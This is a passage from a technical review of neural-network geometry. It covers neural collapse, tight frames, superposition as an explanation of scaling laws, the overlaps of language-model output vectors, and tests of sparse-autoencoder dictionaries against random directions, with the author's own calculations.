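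g = (1/(n−1)) Σ_i (w_i − w̄)·h_i ≤ R/(2(n−1)).

The inequality holds because a·b ≤ (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)/2 for any two vectors, and subtracting the mean can't increase Σ‖w_i‖². For a given R, the loss reaches its minimum only if all margins are equal, w̄ = 0 and h_i = w_i. Then w_i·w_j = ‖w_i‖² − g, and exchanging i and j shows that all the weights have the same length. Their overlaps are therefore equal too, and since the weights sum to zero, they form a simplex. The weight decay strength λ only determines the size of the simplex, which shrinks to zero when λ reaches 1/n.

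If a class has many images, g depends on the images only through their average h, and the penalty for a given average is smallest when all the vectors are equal. This is why the variation within classes vanishes.

The proof assumes that the activation vectors are free, that the classes are equally frequent, and that d ≥ n − 1, which the simplex needs in order to fit. It also penalises the activation vectors directly, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises the weights of the layers that produce them. However, every local minimum of the model's loss is a global minimum. *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on choosing which data to label, summarises the known result that every other critical point is a strict saddle, a point from which some small step lowers the loss.

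### The effect of extra layers

The free-feature model tends to the simplex even without weight decay, when trained by cross-entropy alone. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) cites earlier proofs of this for a model with one linear layer after the free activation vectors. It then proves a different result for L linear layers, with d ≥ n. The simplex is still a local optimum but no longer the global one when L = 2 and there are at least six classes, or when L ≥ 3 and there are at least four.

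Without weight decay the weights keep growing, so in the long run training leads to the arrangement whose smallest margin is largest for weights of a given size. Suppose each of the L + 1 matrices (counting the activation vectors as one) has squared entries that add up to 1, and the classes occupy r dimensions evenly. Each matrix then has r singular values of 1/√r, and their product has r singular values of r^(−(L+1)/2). Using fewer dimensions therefore gives larger scores, and the advantage grows with each added layer.

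Antipodal pairs along perpendicular lines use r = n/2 dimensions, while the simplex uses n − 1. For ten classes, the smallest margins are (own arithmetic):

| Layers L | Simplex | Antipodal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.020 |

For even n, this comparison gives exactly the theorem's thresholds of six and four classes. Garrod and colleagues prove that, in the limit of many layers, the best solution of a certain symmetric form is a regular polygon in a plane. The simplex, the antipodal pairs and the polygon are all tight frames for the spaces they span. Depth therefore makes the network use fewer dimensions, but the arrangement stays tight in these examples.

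In their experiments with ten classes, the number of dimensions in use fell as they added layers. They also prove that the early dynamics of a wide network with random starting weights tend towards the simplex, which may explain why real classifiers so often reach it. Their result concerns linear layers. According to *CÆNL*, *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) proves that certain nonlinear networks approximately collapse at their global optimum, and that the approximation improves with depth.

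### Classes of unequal frequency

In the proof above, every class counts equally in the loss. If some classes are rare, telling two of them apart lowers the average loss very little, while the penalty on their classifier weights stays the same. With enough imbalance, the weights of the rare classes merge into one direction, an effect known as minority collapse. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) traces the discovery of this effect to a model with two groups of classes, one common and one rare.

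One proposed replacement for the simplex under class imbalance is simplex-encoded-labels interpolation. The table of centred scores still has the form of a simplex, but the class averages and classifier weights that produce it have unequal lengths and angles, so the frame is generally not tight.

Unequal weight decay also distorts the lengths. For two classes whose weights have penalty coefficients a_1 and a_2, the loss depends only on the difference w_1 − w_2. The total penalty for a given difference is smallest when the lengths are inversely proportional to the coefficients, so a class with three times the other's coefficient gets a vector one third as long. Abrahao proves that this ratio doesn't depend on how frequent the classes are.

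### More classes than dimensions

For n > d + 1 the simplex no longer fits, and classes have to share dimensions as features do in superposition. In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) worked out what replaces it when all classifier weights and activation vectors have length 1. They divide the scores by a temperature τ before the softmax and let τ approach zero. In this limit, minimizing the loss amounts to maximizing the smallest margin. For a given W, the best h_i makes the smallest margin of class i equal to the distance between w_i and the convex hull of the other weights, meaning the set of all their weighted averages. The best W, which they call a softmax code, therefore makes the smallest of these distances as large as possible.

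A softmax code is a simplex for n ≤ d + 1 and a regular polygon for d = 2, both of which are tight. From n = d + 2 to n = 2d, Alcala and colleagues prove that the softmax codes are exactly the sets without positive overlaps, which are also the sets that reach Rankin's second bound. Some of these sets are not tight. They also found that, with h_i = w_i, the code with the lowest cross-entropy at a positive temperature always consists of n − d simplices in perpendicular subspaces that together span the space.

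A simplex with p vertices has the eigenvalue p/(p−1) in its own subspace, so the whole set is tight only if all the simplices have the same size. Which sizes win depends on the temperature. At high temperatures the sizes are as equal as possible, and at low temperatures the best code has one large simplex and otherwise antipodal pairs. The smallest case with a choice has six classes in four dimensions (own arithmetic):

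| Arrangement | Eigenvalues of S | Loss at τ = 1 | Loss at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two triangles | 3/2, 3/2, 3/2, 3/2 | 0.9361 | 0.000137 |
| Tetrahedron and antipodal pair | 4/3, 4/3, 4/3, 2 | 0.9373 | 0.000124 |

The order of the two sets by cross-entropy reverses at a temperature of about 0.5. According to Jiang and colleagues, face-recognition systems can use temperatures as low as 1/30, and at such values the set that isn't tight has the lower cross-entropy. Both sets still have full capacity, which the toy networks approached under a different loss.

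Beyond n = 2d, softmax codes are mostly unknown. If n grows without limit while d stays fixed, the best vectors spread uniformly over the sphere, a result that Alcala and colleagues credit to earlier work. These vectors form a nearly tight frame, but so do random directions, so near-tightness alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Jiang and colleagues narrowed the last layer of a ResNet to ten dimensions and trained it on the 100 classes of CIFAR100. At low temperatures, the activation vectors collapsed to their class averages, the weights aligned with them, and the smallest distance approached its optimum. Low temperatures also gave the best test accuracy. These measures don't include the frame operator S, so they don't show whether the weights were closer to a tight frame than random vectors would be. Measuring S would be informative at this size, since its eigenvalues for random unit vectors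 would vary by 30 per cent of their mean (own arithmetic).

### Language models as classifiers

A language model that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, is a classifier with one class per token. Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models on *TinyStories*, a collection of simple synthetic stories with 29,233 different tokens. The models' widths ranged from 64 to 1,024, so the load ranged from 457 down to 29 (own arithmetic). Language modeling violates the usual conditions for collapse. There are too many classes, token frequencies are very uneven, the same context can precede different tokens, and training stops long before the error reaches zero.

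As the models grew, variation within classes fell relative to the distances between class averages. The class averages did not align with the classifier weights. The average cosine between class averages fell to a plateau of about 0.001, while the cosines' coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, rose. Wu and Papyan suggest that interference became concentrated in certain pairs of classes.

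Neither number is much evidence for or against a tight frame. If the lengths were equal, centring alone would make the average overlap −0.00003, by Abrahao's identity. In 1,024 dimensions, the interference floor puts the root mean square of the overlaps at 0.031 or more, so their typical size can't be close to 0.001, and positive and negative overlaps must nearly cancel in the average. Dividing by an average so close to zero can make the coefficient of variation rise even if the overlaps become more uniform (own arithmetic).

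Wu and Papyan found a clearer trend in the logarithm of the inverse distance between normalised class averages, which is lowest when they spread evenly over the sphere. It improved consistently with scale. For two unit vectors with cosine c, this quantity is

−½ log(2 − 2c) ≈ −½ log 2 + c/2 + c²/4.

If the class averages have equal lengths, centring fixes the average of c, so what remains is mostly the average of c², which tight frames minimise. But in the widest models, random directions would have a mean squared overlap only 3.6 per cent above the floor (own arithmetic). The trend shows that class averages became less clustered, but not whether they came closer to a tight frame than random directions would.

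Abrahao measured how much of the variance near the output lies within classes, that is, among contexts that precede the same token, in 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The share was between 79 and 91 per cent in 13 of the models and 69 per cent in the other, which was degenerate, so by this measure the classes are far from collapsed.

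More training is unlikely to remove this variation, because the model needs it. Suppose that a and b are two tokens of the same category, such as two verbs. The model's log-odds between them are u·h, where u is the difference of their output weights. If the context affects the choice, u·h has to vary, and so does h. Abrahao turns this into a lower bound for the binary case,

variance of u·h ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I,

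where q is the average probability of a and I is the mutual information between the choice and the context. All 286 token pairs tested satisfied the bound, as they must, with a median variance 21 times the minimum. It explains why some variation is necessary, but not why there is so much.

Grouping tokens into categories doesn't produce a regular simplex either. In all 14 models, the centred averages of more frequent categories tended to be shorter. In the Pythia models, the share of variance between categories peaked at 15 to 21 per cent within the first thousand training steps, then fell to 5–7 per cent. It partly recovered in four of the six model sizes. Image classifiers, by contrast, keep approaching the simplex late in training.

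### Whether the geometry helps

In the 2020 experiments, training past zero training error raised test accuracy for 18 of the 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. Accuracy fell for the other three, two of which were on ImageNet, where the larger drop was from 65.04 to 62.38 per cent. The networks collapsed further during this extra training, but longer training changes much besides the geometry, so the gains may have other causes. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports several settings in which more collapse on the training data coincided with worse test performance.

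Wu and Papyan trained 21 language models with the same architecture and training time, varying only the random order of the data. Evenness of spread, measured by log distance, accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in validation loss, equality of angles for 22 per cent, and equality of lengths for 3 per cent. Model size cannot explain these results because it was constant, but they are still correlations from one small architecture.

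Fixing the classifier in advance is a more direct test. Several groups set the w_i to a simplex before training and train only the earlier layers, either to save computation or to protect rare classes. Wu and Papyan cite a result that collapse then occurs even with imbalanced classes. *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2026), on radar images, describes mixed findings. In one comparison a fixed simplex did better than orthogonal initialisation, while elsewhere an orthogonality constraint on the weights led to faster collapse than a fixed simplex.

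If n ≤ d, centring n orthonormal weight vectors gives a simplex. Centring subtracts the same amount from every score, which the softmax ignores, so a fixed orthonormal classifier and its simplex give identical probabilities after rescaling (own arithmetic). Any difference in accuracy between orthonormal and simplex classifiers has to come from something other than the angles, such as the scale, the loss, or whether the weights can move during training.

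Jiang and colleagues set each classifier weight vector w_i to a running average of its class's activation vectors. In networks trained from scratch, this classifier matched a learned one. When they fine-tuned a pretrained network, it reached 98.00 per cent accuracy on CIFAR10, against 97.00 for the learned classifier, and 90.67 per cent on STL10, against 87.42. The results suggest that aligning weights with class averages is useful, whatever shape the averages form.

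Jiang and colleagues also ran an experiment that holds the shape constant. They trained a ResNet with a two-dimensional last layer on four classes (automobile, truck, cat and dog), for which the softmax code is a square. When trained freely, the network placed cat and dog next to each other in all five runs. They then fixed the classifier to each of the three possible assignments of classes to corners. Test accuracy was 89.95 per cent with cat and dog at opposite corners, and 91.90 and 92.13 per cent with them adjacent. All three classifiers are the same tight frame, with S = 2·I, so the loss of about two points comes from which classes are neighbours, which doesn't affect the frame operator.

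## Output weights of language models and the effect of width

The output matrix of a language model has one vector w_i for each token. Anyone with the weights knows n and all the directions exactly, which is rarely possible for other features. With around 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, the vectors must overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that these overlaps help to explain why larger language models have a lower loss, because interference between the vectors adds a loss proportional to 1/d.

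### Weight decay and the degree of superposition

Liu and colleagues trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), on features of unequal frequency. Feature i is active with probability p_i, which falls as i increases, and an active feature has a strength between 0 and 2. In most runs one feature was active on average.

They used both ordinary and negative weight decay to control how many features the network represents. Negative weight decay pulls each w_i towards length 1. They counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2. Networks with enough ordinary weight decay represented about d features, while those with negative weight decay represented nearly all n.

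When the network represents only about d features, which is called weak superposition, the loss comes from the ignored features and equals 4/3 times the sum of their frequencies. If the frequency p_i is proportional to i^(−α) with α > 1, and the network represents the d most frequent features, the loss falls as d^(−(α−1)). The exponent then depends on the data, and the loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

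In strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/d for very different frequency distributions. With 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, the fitted exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05 for exponentially falling frequencies, 1.0 ± 0.1 for a power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 for a linear decline.

### Why interference costs about 1/d

Liu and colleagues give a short argument for the 1/d law. As in the earlier toy model, the error that one active feature causes in another's output grows with their squared overlap. When n is much larger than d, the interference floor puts the average squared overlap at about 1/d.

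This leaves out the number of features. Suppose E features are active on average, with mean squared strength q. The false signal on each inactive feature has a mean square of about Eq/d, which adds up to about nEq/d over n features. A network that outputs zero for everything has a loss of Eq, which is smaller whenever n > d. Representing all the features is therefore worthwhile only if the bias and the ReLU remove most of the false signals.

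If the false signals are roughly normally distributed, a bias of −β lets through only a fraction of about E/n of them when

β² = 2(Eq/d) log(n/E).

The same bias lowers the output of every active feature by β. Making the vectors slightly longer than 1 compensates for this on average. If the strengths have variance σ², the squared error left on each active feature is β²σ²/q, and the total for E active features is

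loss ≈ 2σ²E² log(n/E)/d (own arithmetic).

In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) obtain the same expression, divided by n because they average over features. The factor 1/d comes from β², which is proportional to the mean squared overlap. Going from overlap to loss requires assuming that the network represents every feature and that the false signals behave like independent noise. Under these assumptions, the arrangement of the vectors affects the loss only through the mean squared overlap. This is also 1/d for random directions, so the exponent would be the same if training left the vectors in random directions. A tight frame would lower the loss by the small percentage that separates the mean squared overlap of random directions from its minimum.

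### Which features become ETF-like

In strongly superposed networks, the lengths of the feature vectors formed two groups, one slightly above 1 and one slightly below. The more frequent features had the longer vectors. When there were enough features, about d²/2 of them were in the longer group, close to the largest number that a real ETF allows. The mean squared overlap of the vectors in this group was close to the interference floor.

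That last result is weak evidence for an ETF. With d²/2 vectors, random directions are 22 per cent above the floor at d = 10 but only 2 per cent above it at d = 100 (own arithmetic). Liu and colleagues also compared the variance of the absolute overlaps, which is a better test. This variance is zero for an ETF and about 0.36/d for random directions (own arithmetic). For most of the trained networks it was well below the random value, especially when the features had similar frequencies, so training had made the overlaps more equal than chance would. When the frequencies fell steeply, the variance could exceed the random value, which Liu and colleagues attribute to frequent features taking up more room.

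The rarer features had mean squared overlaps above 1/d, in some networks close to 1. The ETF-like set is therefore only part of W, and Liu and colleagues use this division to explain why the loss falls faster than 1/d when feature frequencies are very uneven. If the features beyond the first d²/2 account for most of the loss, the loss is proportional to the sum of their frequencies, which falls as d^(−2(α−1)). The measured exponents were close to the larger of 1 and 2(α−1), but Liu and colleagues say they cannot derive this result. They also call the division into two groups too simple, since the room a feature gets probably shrinks gradually as its frequency falls.

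The Gram matrix may not be enough to recognise an ETF. Ivanitskiy and colleagues discuss a related toy model that uses separate matrices to store and read features, where the product of the two matrices has equal diagonal entries and small off-diagonal entries with mean zero. They note that a nearly centred ETF and a matrix of independent normal entries both have Gram matrices like this.

### When networks represent every feature

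The 2025 experiments used negative weight decay to produce strong superposition. Guo and colleagues studied when a network would represent every feature because doing so lowers the loss. They varied the width and the number of active features. Their main example has 10,000 equally frequent features, of which 50 are active on average. In narrow networks, some features had vectors of substantial length and the rest had vectors of almost zero length, even though the features were statistically identical. The share of features represented grew with width until it reached 100 per cent.

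The transition happens at the width where ignoring a feature adds about as much loss as representing it. Ignoring all of them gives a loss of Eq, so by the formula above the critical width is proportional to E log(n/E). The loss depends only weakly on width below this point and falls approximately as 1/d above it. If frequencies are unequal, the transition happens at a larger width and the loss is lower.

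The loss also depends on E differently in the two studies. In the 2025 runs, it was roughly proportional to E for E between 1 and about 7. Guo and colleagues found that it was proportional to E below the critical width but grew approximately quadratically above it, as the formula predicts when many features are active together.

To predict the loss, they replaced the interference with normally distributed noise whose variance matches the interference floor. The predictions matched the losses of trained networks well but were slightly too high at large widths. In their example, E log(n/E) is 265, and at that width the interference from random directions would be less than 3 per cent above the floor (own arithmetic). The good fit therefore doesn't show that the networks learned tight frames.

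### Overlaps and loss in language models

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with public weights (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as one feature, a mapping they call naive in their conference slides. Every token had a vector of nonzero length, so by their definition all the models were in strong superposition. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, for which the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/d.

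They scaled the token vectors to unit length and calculated the overlap of every pair. The mean squared overlap roughly followed 1/d, but they did not fit a line because the data were so noisy.

For the loss, they evaluated the models on four text collections and fitted

loss = C/d^a + constant,

with the same C and a for all models and a separate constant for each combination of family and collection. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a set of language models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results on the number of parameters. Both values are about two standard errors below 1.

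Language models minimise cross-entropy, so linking their loss to overlaps takes another argument. Liu and colleagues assume that when the next token should be i, the final activation vector is w_i scaled to length 1. Suppose all token vectors have length ρ, and let c_ij be the cosine between w_i and w_j. Token j then has the score ρc_ij, and the loss is

log(1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(ρc_ij − ρ)).

If every ρc_ij is small, the exponential is approximately e^(−ρ)(1 + ρc_ij + ρ²c_ij²/2). The first term doesn't depend on the width. Liu and colleagues argue that the sum of the linear terms doesn't either, because it reflects which tokens can follow the same text. That leaves the quadratic terms, whose squared cosines average about 1/d. The argument requires ρ to stay constant as models grow, and the average length of the token vectors did change little with model size.

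The assumption about the activation vector is harder to defend. The measurements on neural collapse in language models showed that contexts preceding the same token produce widely varying activations. The vector's length is also uncertain. Transformers normalise the final activation vector so that its typical coordinate is about 1, which makes its length about √d before a learned rescaling. At that length, a typical overlap of 1/√d would give a false score that doesn't shrink with width (own arithmetic). The argument therefore holds only if the learned rescaling offsets the growth in length.

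### What the overlaps reveal about tightness

The mean squared overlap also determines how unequal the eigenvalues of S are. Let m be the mean squared overlap of n unit vectors, and let v be the standard deviation of the eigenvalues divided by their mean. The frame potential formula gives

1 + v² = (d/n)(1 + (n−1)m).

For 50,000 token vectors in 1,024 dimensions (own arithmetic):

| Mean squared overlap, times d | Spread v of the eigenvalues |
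|---|---|
| 0.98 (tight frame) | 0% |
| 1.00 (random directions) | 14% |
| 1.5 | 72% |
| 2 | 101% |

Distinguishing a tight frame from random directions would require knowing the mean squared overlap to within 2 per cent. In data too noisy for a fitted line, even a difference of a factor of 1.5 or 2 would be hard to notice, though it would mean that the eigenvalues were far more unequal than those of a random set. So a rough 1/d trend is compatible with a tight frame, random directions, or vectors much less evenly spread than either.

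Liu and colleagues calculated the variance of the absolute overlaps for each language model as a step towards the mean square. They compared the variance with its value for random directions for the toy model, but not for the language models. That comparison would show whether the token directions are closer to equiangular than random directions are, and the eigenvalues of S would show whether they are closer to a tight frame. Neither test appears to have been published for the output matrix of a language model.

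### Anisotropy

Research on anisotropy, the unequal use of directions in a space, gives indirect evidence against tightness. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) summarises the early findings. Mu and Viswanath showed in 2018 that trained word vectors share a large common mean and a few dominant directions, which reflect word frequency more than meaning. Removing the mean and these directions improved performance on other tasks. In 2019, Gao and colleagues described a similar effect in text-generating networks, and Ethayarajh found anisotropy across the layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. *Kronecker Embeddings* also compares six recent models. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model, so results from a few model families may not apply to others.

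Even a modest common mean rules out a tight frame. Suppose all token vectors have the same length and the squared length of their mean is a tenth of each vector's squared length. The average cosine is then about 0.1, so the mean squared overlap is at least 0.01, about ten times the tight-frame value of 1/d at a width of 1,024. The largest eigenvalue of S is at least 102 times the average (own arithmetic).

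In an output matrix, however, the common mean has no effect on the loss, because it adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the softmax unchanged. A model whose output matrix is far from tight could therefore make exactly the same predictions as one whose matrix is tight. A useful test of tightness would subtract the mean first. It would also need a rule for handling the learned rescaling before the output, because multiplying this rescaling into W generally changes the eigenvalues of S without changing any prediction.

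After centring, one common measure of isotropy is closely related to tightness. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) shows that a measure called IsoScore* depends on the eigenvalues λ_k of a (slightly adjusted) covariance matrix only through

(Σ_k λ_k)²/Σ_k λ_k².

This ratio equals d/(1 + v²), so it reaches its maximum, d, only when all eigenvalues are equal (own arithmetic). Centred token vectors with a perfect score, calculated without the adjustment, would form a tight frame. Like v, the measure doesn't show which directions the vectors are concentrated in.

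*On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) predicts very unequal eigenvalues. It derives, under assumptions about language statistics, that the k-th largest eigenvalue of the embeddings' covariance matrix is proportional to k^(−α) with α > 1, following the token frequencies. At a width of 1,024, the ratio above would then be at most 34. If the frame operator of unit token vectors had this spectrum, their mean squared overlap would be at least about 30 times 1/d at that width. Increasing the width to 4,096 would lower the overlap by less than a third, whereas the 1/d law requires it to fall by three quarters (own arithmetic). The two accounts can't both describe the same set of unit vectors, but they may not have to, because the derivation ties the eigenvalues to how often tokens occur, whereas Liu and colleagues gave every token in the output matrix equal weight.

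### Width, depth and other explanations

Wider language models usually have more layers too, so a fit to width alone mixes the effects of width and depth. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) gave width, depth and the amount of training data separate terms and fitted their sum to about 200 Chinchilla results. The fitted exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. They proposed the sum on theoretical grounds but did not derive it.

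The separate depth term could explain why the earlier exponents were below 1. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows as d^2.52, so the number of layers grows as about d^0.52. If both exponents are really 1 and the width term is twice the depth term, fitting a single power of d would give an exponent of about 0.84 (own arithmetic), close to the earlier 0.88.

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) assume exponents of exactly 1 for both width and depth and fit only the coefficients. They consider the evidence from Pythia less conclusive because its models cover a limited range of sizes, and they rely more on Chinchilla. These refits, like the new toy model, come from the group behind the 2025 paper, and there seems to be no independent replication.

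An exponent near 1 isn't enough to establish its cause. Liu and Gore describe the mainstream view, in which the loss follows a power law because the data do. In this view, a model learns frequent features or skills first, and the exponent depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. If the features are tokens, with α near 1, weak superposition would give an exponent near 0, which doesn't match the observed value. But the relevant features may not be tokens, and α = 1.9 would give an exponent of 0.9 (own arithmetic).

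Averaging is another possible cause. If many neurons perform the same task with independent errors, the mean squared error of their average is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. Liu and colleagues argue that this applies when a network has more neurons than it needs, whereas in superposition it has too few.

Other studies of model shape raise doubts about the additive formula. The formula implies that the best ratio of width to depth is constant, at about 64 for Chinchilla. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained 30 transformers with 17 million to 7 billion parameters and found that the best width and depth grow as powers of compute, with an exponent 2.8 times as large for width as for depth. They also report that beyond a certain depth, adding layers raises the loss, which is impossible if the loss is a sum of terms that fall with width and depth. In one comparison,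 a model with 64 layers and 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 higher than one with 32 layers and 6.86 billion. Difficulties in training deep networks could explain this result, but the formula has no term for them.

*The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) studies the effect of shape through a different kind of overlap, using gradients instead of token vectors to measure how large a model's responses to input changes are and how closely they align. It compares this measure with the loss across 152 language-model shapes and twelve parameter budgets, and finds a region where both are low for models with 10 to 50 million parameters. Like the fits to width, this is a correlation. Changing the overlaps of the output vectors while keeping width and depth fixed would test the superposition account more directly.

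## Sparse-autoencoder dictionaries compared with random directions

A language model's output matrix has one labelled direction for each token, but the features inside the model come without labels or even a list. Researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite the activations of one layer of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a list z of n nonnegative numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as

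h ≈ z_1w_1 + … + z_nw_n + constant.

Many SAEs enforce sparsity with TopK, which keeps the k largest numbers in the list and sets the rest to zero. Apart from the constant, the decoder has the same form as h = Wx, with the estimated strengths z in place of the true ones, so its columns are n feature directions in d dimensions. Usually n is much larger than d. The decoder matrices are often public, so anyone can compute the overlaps, leverages and frame operator of their columns.

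However, these directions depend on the autoencoder as well as the model. The researcher chooses n, so the load isn't a property of the model. For one layer of the language model Pythia-160m, EleutherAI released dictionaries with loads from about 5 to 85. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, which doesn't favour even spacing, and training can split one feature of the model into several dictionary entries. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues kept the directions of some SAEs close to their random starting values, and that these SAEs still scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary directions are the model's feature directions.

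SAEs also struggle with features that vary along a curve or surface. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) concludes that they cover such a shape with many localised, partly redundant entries instead of capturing it as a unit. Suppose 64 entries evenly cover a circle in a plane perpendicular to all other entries. They form a tight frame for that plane with eigenvalue 32. If the dictionary's overall load is 16, the plane has twice its share of entries, so the dictionary as a whole is not tight (own arithmetic). The autoencoder determines the number of entries, even though the circle itself is in the model.

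### Forty released matrices

Borobia and colleagues measured R_geom, the least interference that any linear readout can achieve relative to the floor, for 40 public matrices. Of these, 24 are SAE decoders. The other 16 are weight matrices from the language model LFM2.5-350M itself, one per layer, whose columns are the directions in which that layer's neurons change the activation vector.

| Matrices | Number | Dimensions d | Load n/d | R_geom |
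|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 2,048 | 16 | 1.0055 to 1.1849 |
| SAEs on Qwen3.5-2B | 4 | 2,048 | 16 | 1.0306 to 1.1704 |
| SAEs on Qwen3-8B | 3 | 4,096 | 16 | 1.0178 to 1.2018 |
| SAEs on Pythia-160m | 3 | 768 | 5.3 to 85.3 | 1.0674 to 1.0749 |
| SAEs on SmolLM2-135M | 10 | 576 | 64 | 1.0105 to 1.1351 |
| Neurons of LFM2.5-350M | 16 | 1,024 | 4.5 | 1.0083 and above |

All 40 matrices had a higher R_geom than random directions of the same n and d, for which it was at most 1.0005. So even with the best linear readout, features in these dictionaries interfere up to 20 per cent more than random directions would. Each comparison used a single random draw, which is enough because R_geom hardly varies between draws at these sizes.

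Borobia and colleagues scaled every column to length 1 before measuring. Otherwise, the result would depend heavily on a few short columns. Shortening only 70 of 32,768 random directions in 2,048 dimensions to a tenth of their length would raise R_geom from 1.00 to about 1.21, which is higher than in any of the released matrices (own arithmetic). When all columns have the same length, the excess over 1.00 must come from their directions.

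Crowding is one way features can end up with low leverage. If m features have the same direction, each has a leverage of at most 1/m. At load 16 the average leverage is 1/16, so each feature in a group of 32 with nearly identical directions has at most about half the average (own arithmetic). Features with low leverage dominate R_geom, so splitting features into similar entries could raise it.

Borobia and colleagues also used the smallest leverage in each matrix to calculate how many features can be active before linear detection is certain to fail for at least one feature. This limit ranged from 13 to 45, which was 4 to 40 lower than for the matching random directions. Like the affine recovery frontier, it describes the worst case. Random directions have a limit of only about 25 to 67 for these shapes, and the SAEs are designed to have 50 or 64 active entries. In most cases, the random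 set would therefore exceed its limit too (own arithmetic). Since R_geom and this limit both come from the leverages, their agreement isn't independent evidence.

### Depth and dictionary size

The layer affected R_geom more than the size of the dictionary did. In all three Qwen models, a dictionary from the middle of the network had the highest R_geom and the one from the deepest sampled layer had the lowest. In Qwen3-8B, for example, R_geom was 1.08 at layer 4, 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at layer 30. The other models followed this pattern less closely. SmolLM2 had its lowest value at layer 3, and LFM2.5 had its lowest at the layer before the last.

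The Pythia dictionaries share a layer, a width and k = 64, so comparing them isolates the effect of load. R_geom was 1.067 at load 5.3, 1.075 at load 42.7 and 1.073 at load 85.3, so a sixteenfold increase in dictionary size barely changed it. But the leverages became much more uneven, as their standard deviation rose from 28 to 47 per cent of their mean.

These two results are compatible because R_geom is much more sensitive to low leverages than to high ones. If the leverages in the largest dictionary were spread narrowly and symmetrically around their mean, the rule for small spreads would predict an R_geom of about 1.22 instead of 1.07 (own arithmetic). The larger dictionaries must therefore have gained mostly features with unusually high leverage, which point in directions that few other features share.

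### Autoencoders on an untrained model

The excess could be a by-product of fitting an SAE, in which case it would reveal nothing about the model. Random directions can't test this because they have never gone through SAE training. EleutherAI had released a suitable comparison: one set of SAEs for SmolLM2-135M and another for a copy of it with random weights. Both sets used the same recipe, the same data and the same ten layers. These are the values of R_geom for five of the layers:

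| Layer | Trained model | Randomly initialised model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0512 | 1.0038 |
| 3 | 1.0105 | 1.0045 |
| 9 | 1.0207 | 1.0061 |
| 18 | 1.1351 | 1.0064 |
| 27 | 1.0319 | 1.0065 |

R_geom was higher for the trained model at all ten layers. For the random model it stayed between 1.0038 and 1.0065 and hardly changed with depth. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the excess reflects what the model has learned.

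I think this is right for most of the excess, but not all. The random model's values are still well above the 1.0001 for random directions of the same shape, and its leverages vary about ten times as much as theirs. At layer 3, the random model's excess is more than 40 per cent of the trained model's (my calculation). Fitting an SAE therefore makes leverage somewhat uneven even when the model has learned nothing.

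It is also unclear which learned property is responsible. Training changes how a model's activations vary as well as which features they contain, and an SAE puts more entries where the activations vary most. Fitting SAEs to random data with the same covariance as the trained model's activations would help separate the two explanations. There is also only one such pair of models, a small one with 135 million parameters.

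### Even leverage without tightness

Since R_geom is above 1 for all 40 matrices, none of them is tight once its columns are scaled to length 1. But R_geom doesn't show how far from tight they are, because the frame operator can be uneven without this affecting the leverages, as with the umbrella ribs in an earlier section. Suppose we draw random directions in 1,000 dimensions at load 16, stretch half of the dimensions so that the eigenvalues of S are about ten times as large there, and scale the vectors back to length 1. Stretching doesn't change the leverages, and rescaling changes them very little, because in so many dimensions the stretched vectors have almost the same length. R_geom is then about 1.0015, lower than for any of the 40 matrices, but features read with their own directions have 1.8 times the least possible interference (own arithmetic).

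Ranking the 40 matrices by R_geom may therefore give a different order from ranking them by tightness. The eigenvalues of S, which can be computed from the matrices alone, would show whether it does.

Another problem is that some dictionary entries are dead, meaning they never become active on real data. Dead entries don't affect what the SAE computes, but their directions still contribute to S and therefore to every other feature's leverage, so two SAEs that behave identically can have different values of R_geom. The largest dictionaries probably have the most dead entries. Removing them would require activation data, which Borobia and colleagues chose not to use so that anyone could repeat the measurements in seconds.

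The study is a preprint, and its current version corrects a theorem behind the limit on active features. The theorem holds only for leverages up to 1/2. This doesn't affect the dictionaries, because their average leverage is at most 0.22 and their smallest is lower (own arithmetic). Borobia and colleagues haven't tested whether a higher R_geom makes a dictionary worse at tasks such as reconstructing activations or steering a model.

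### Overlaps and eigenvalues in an image model

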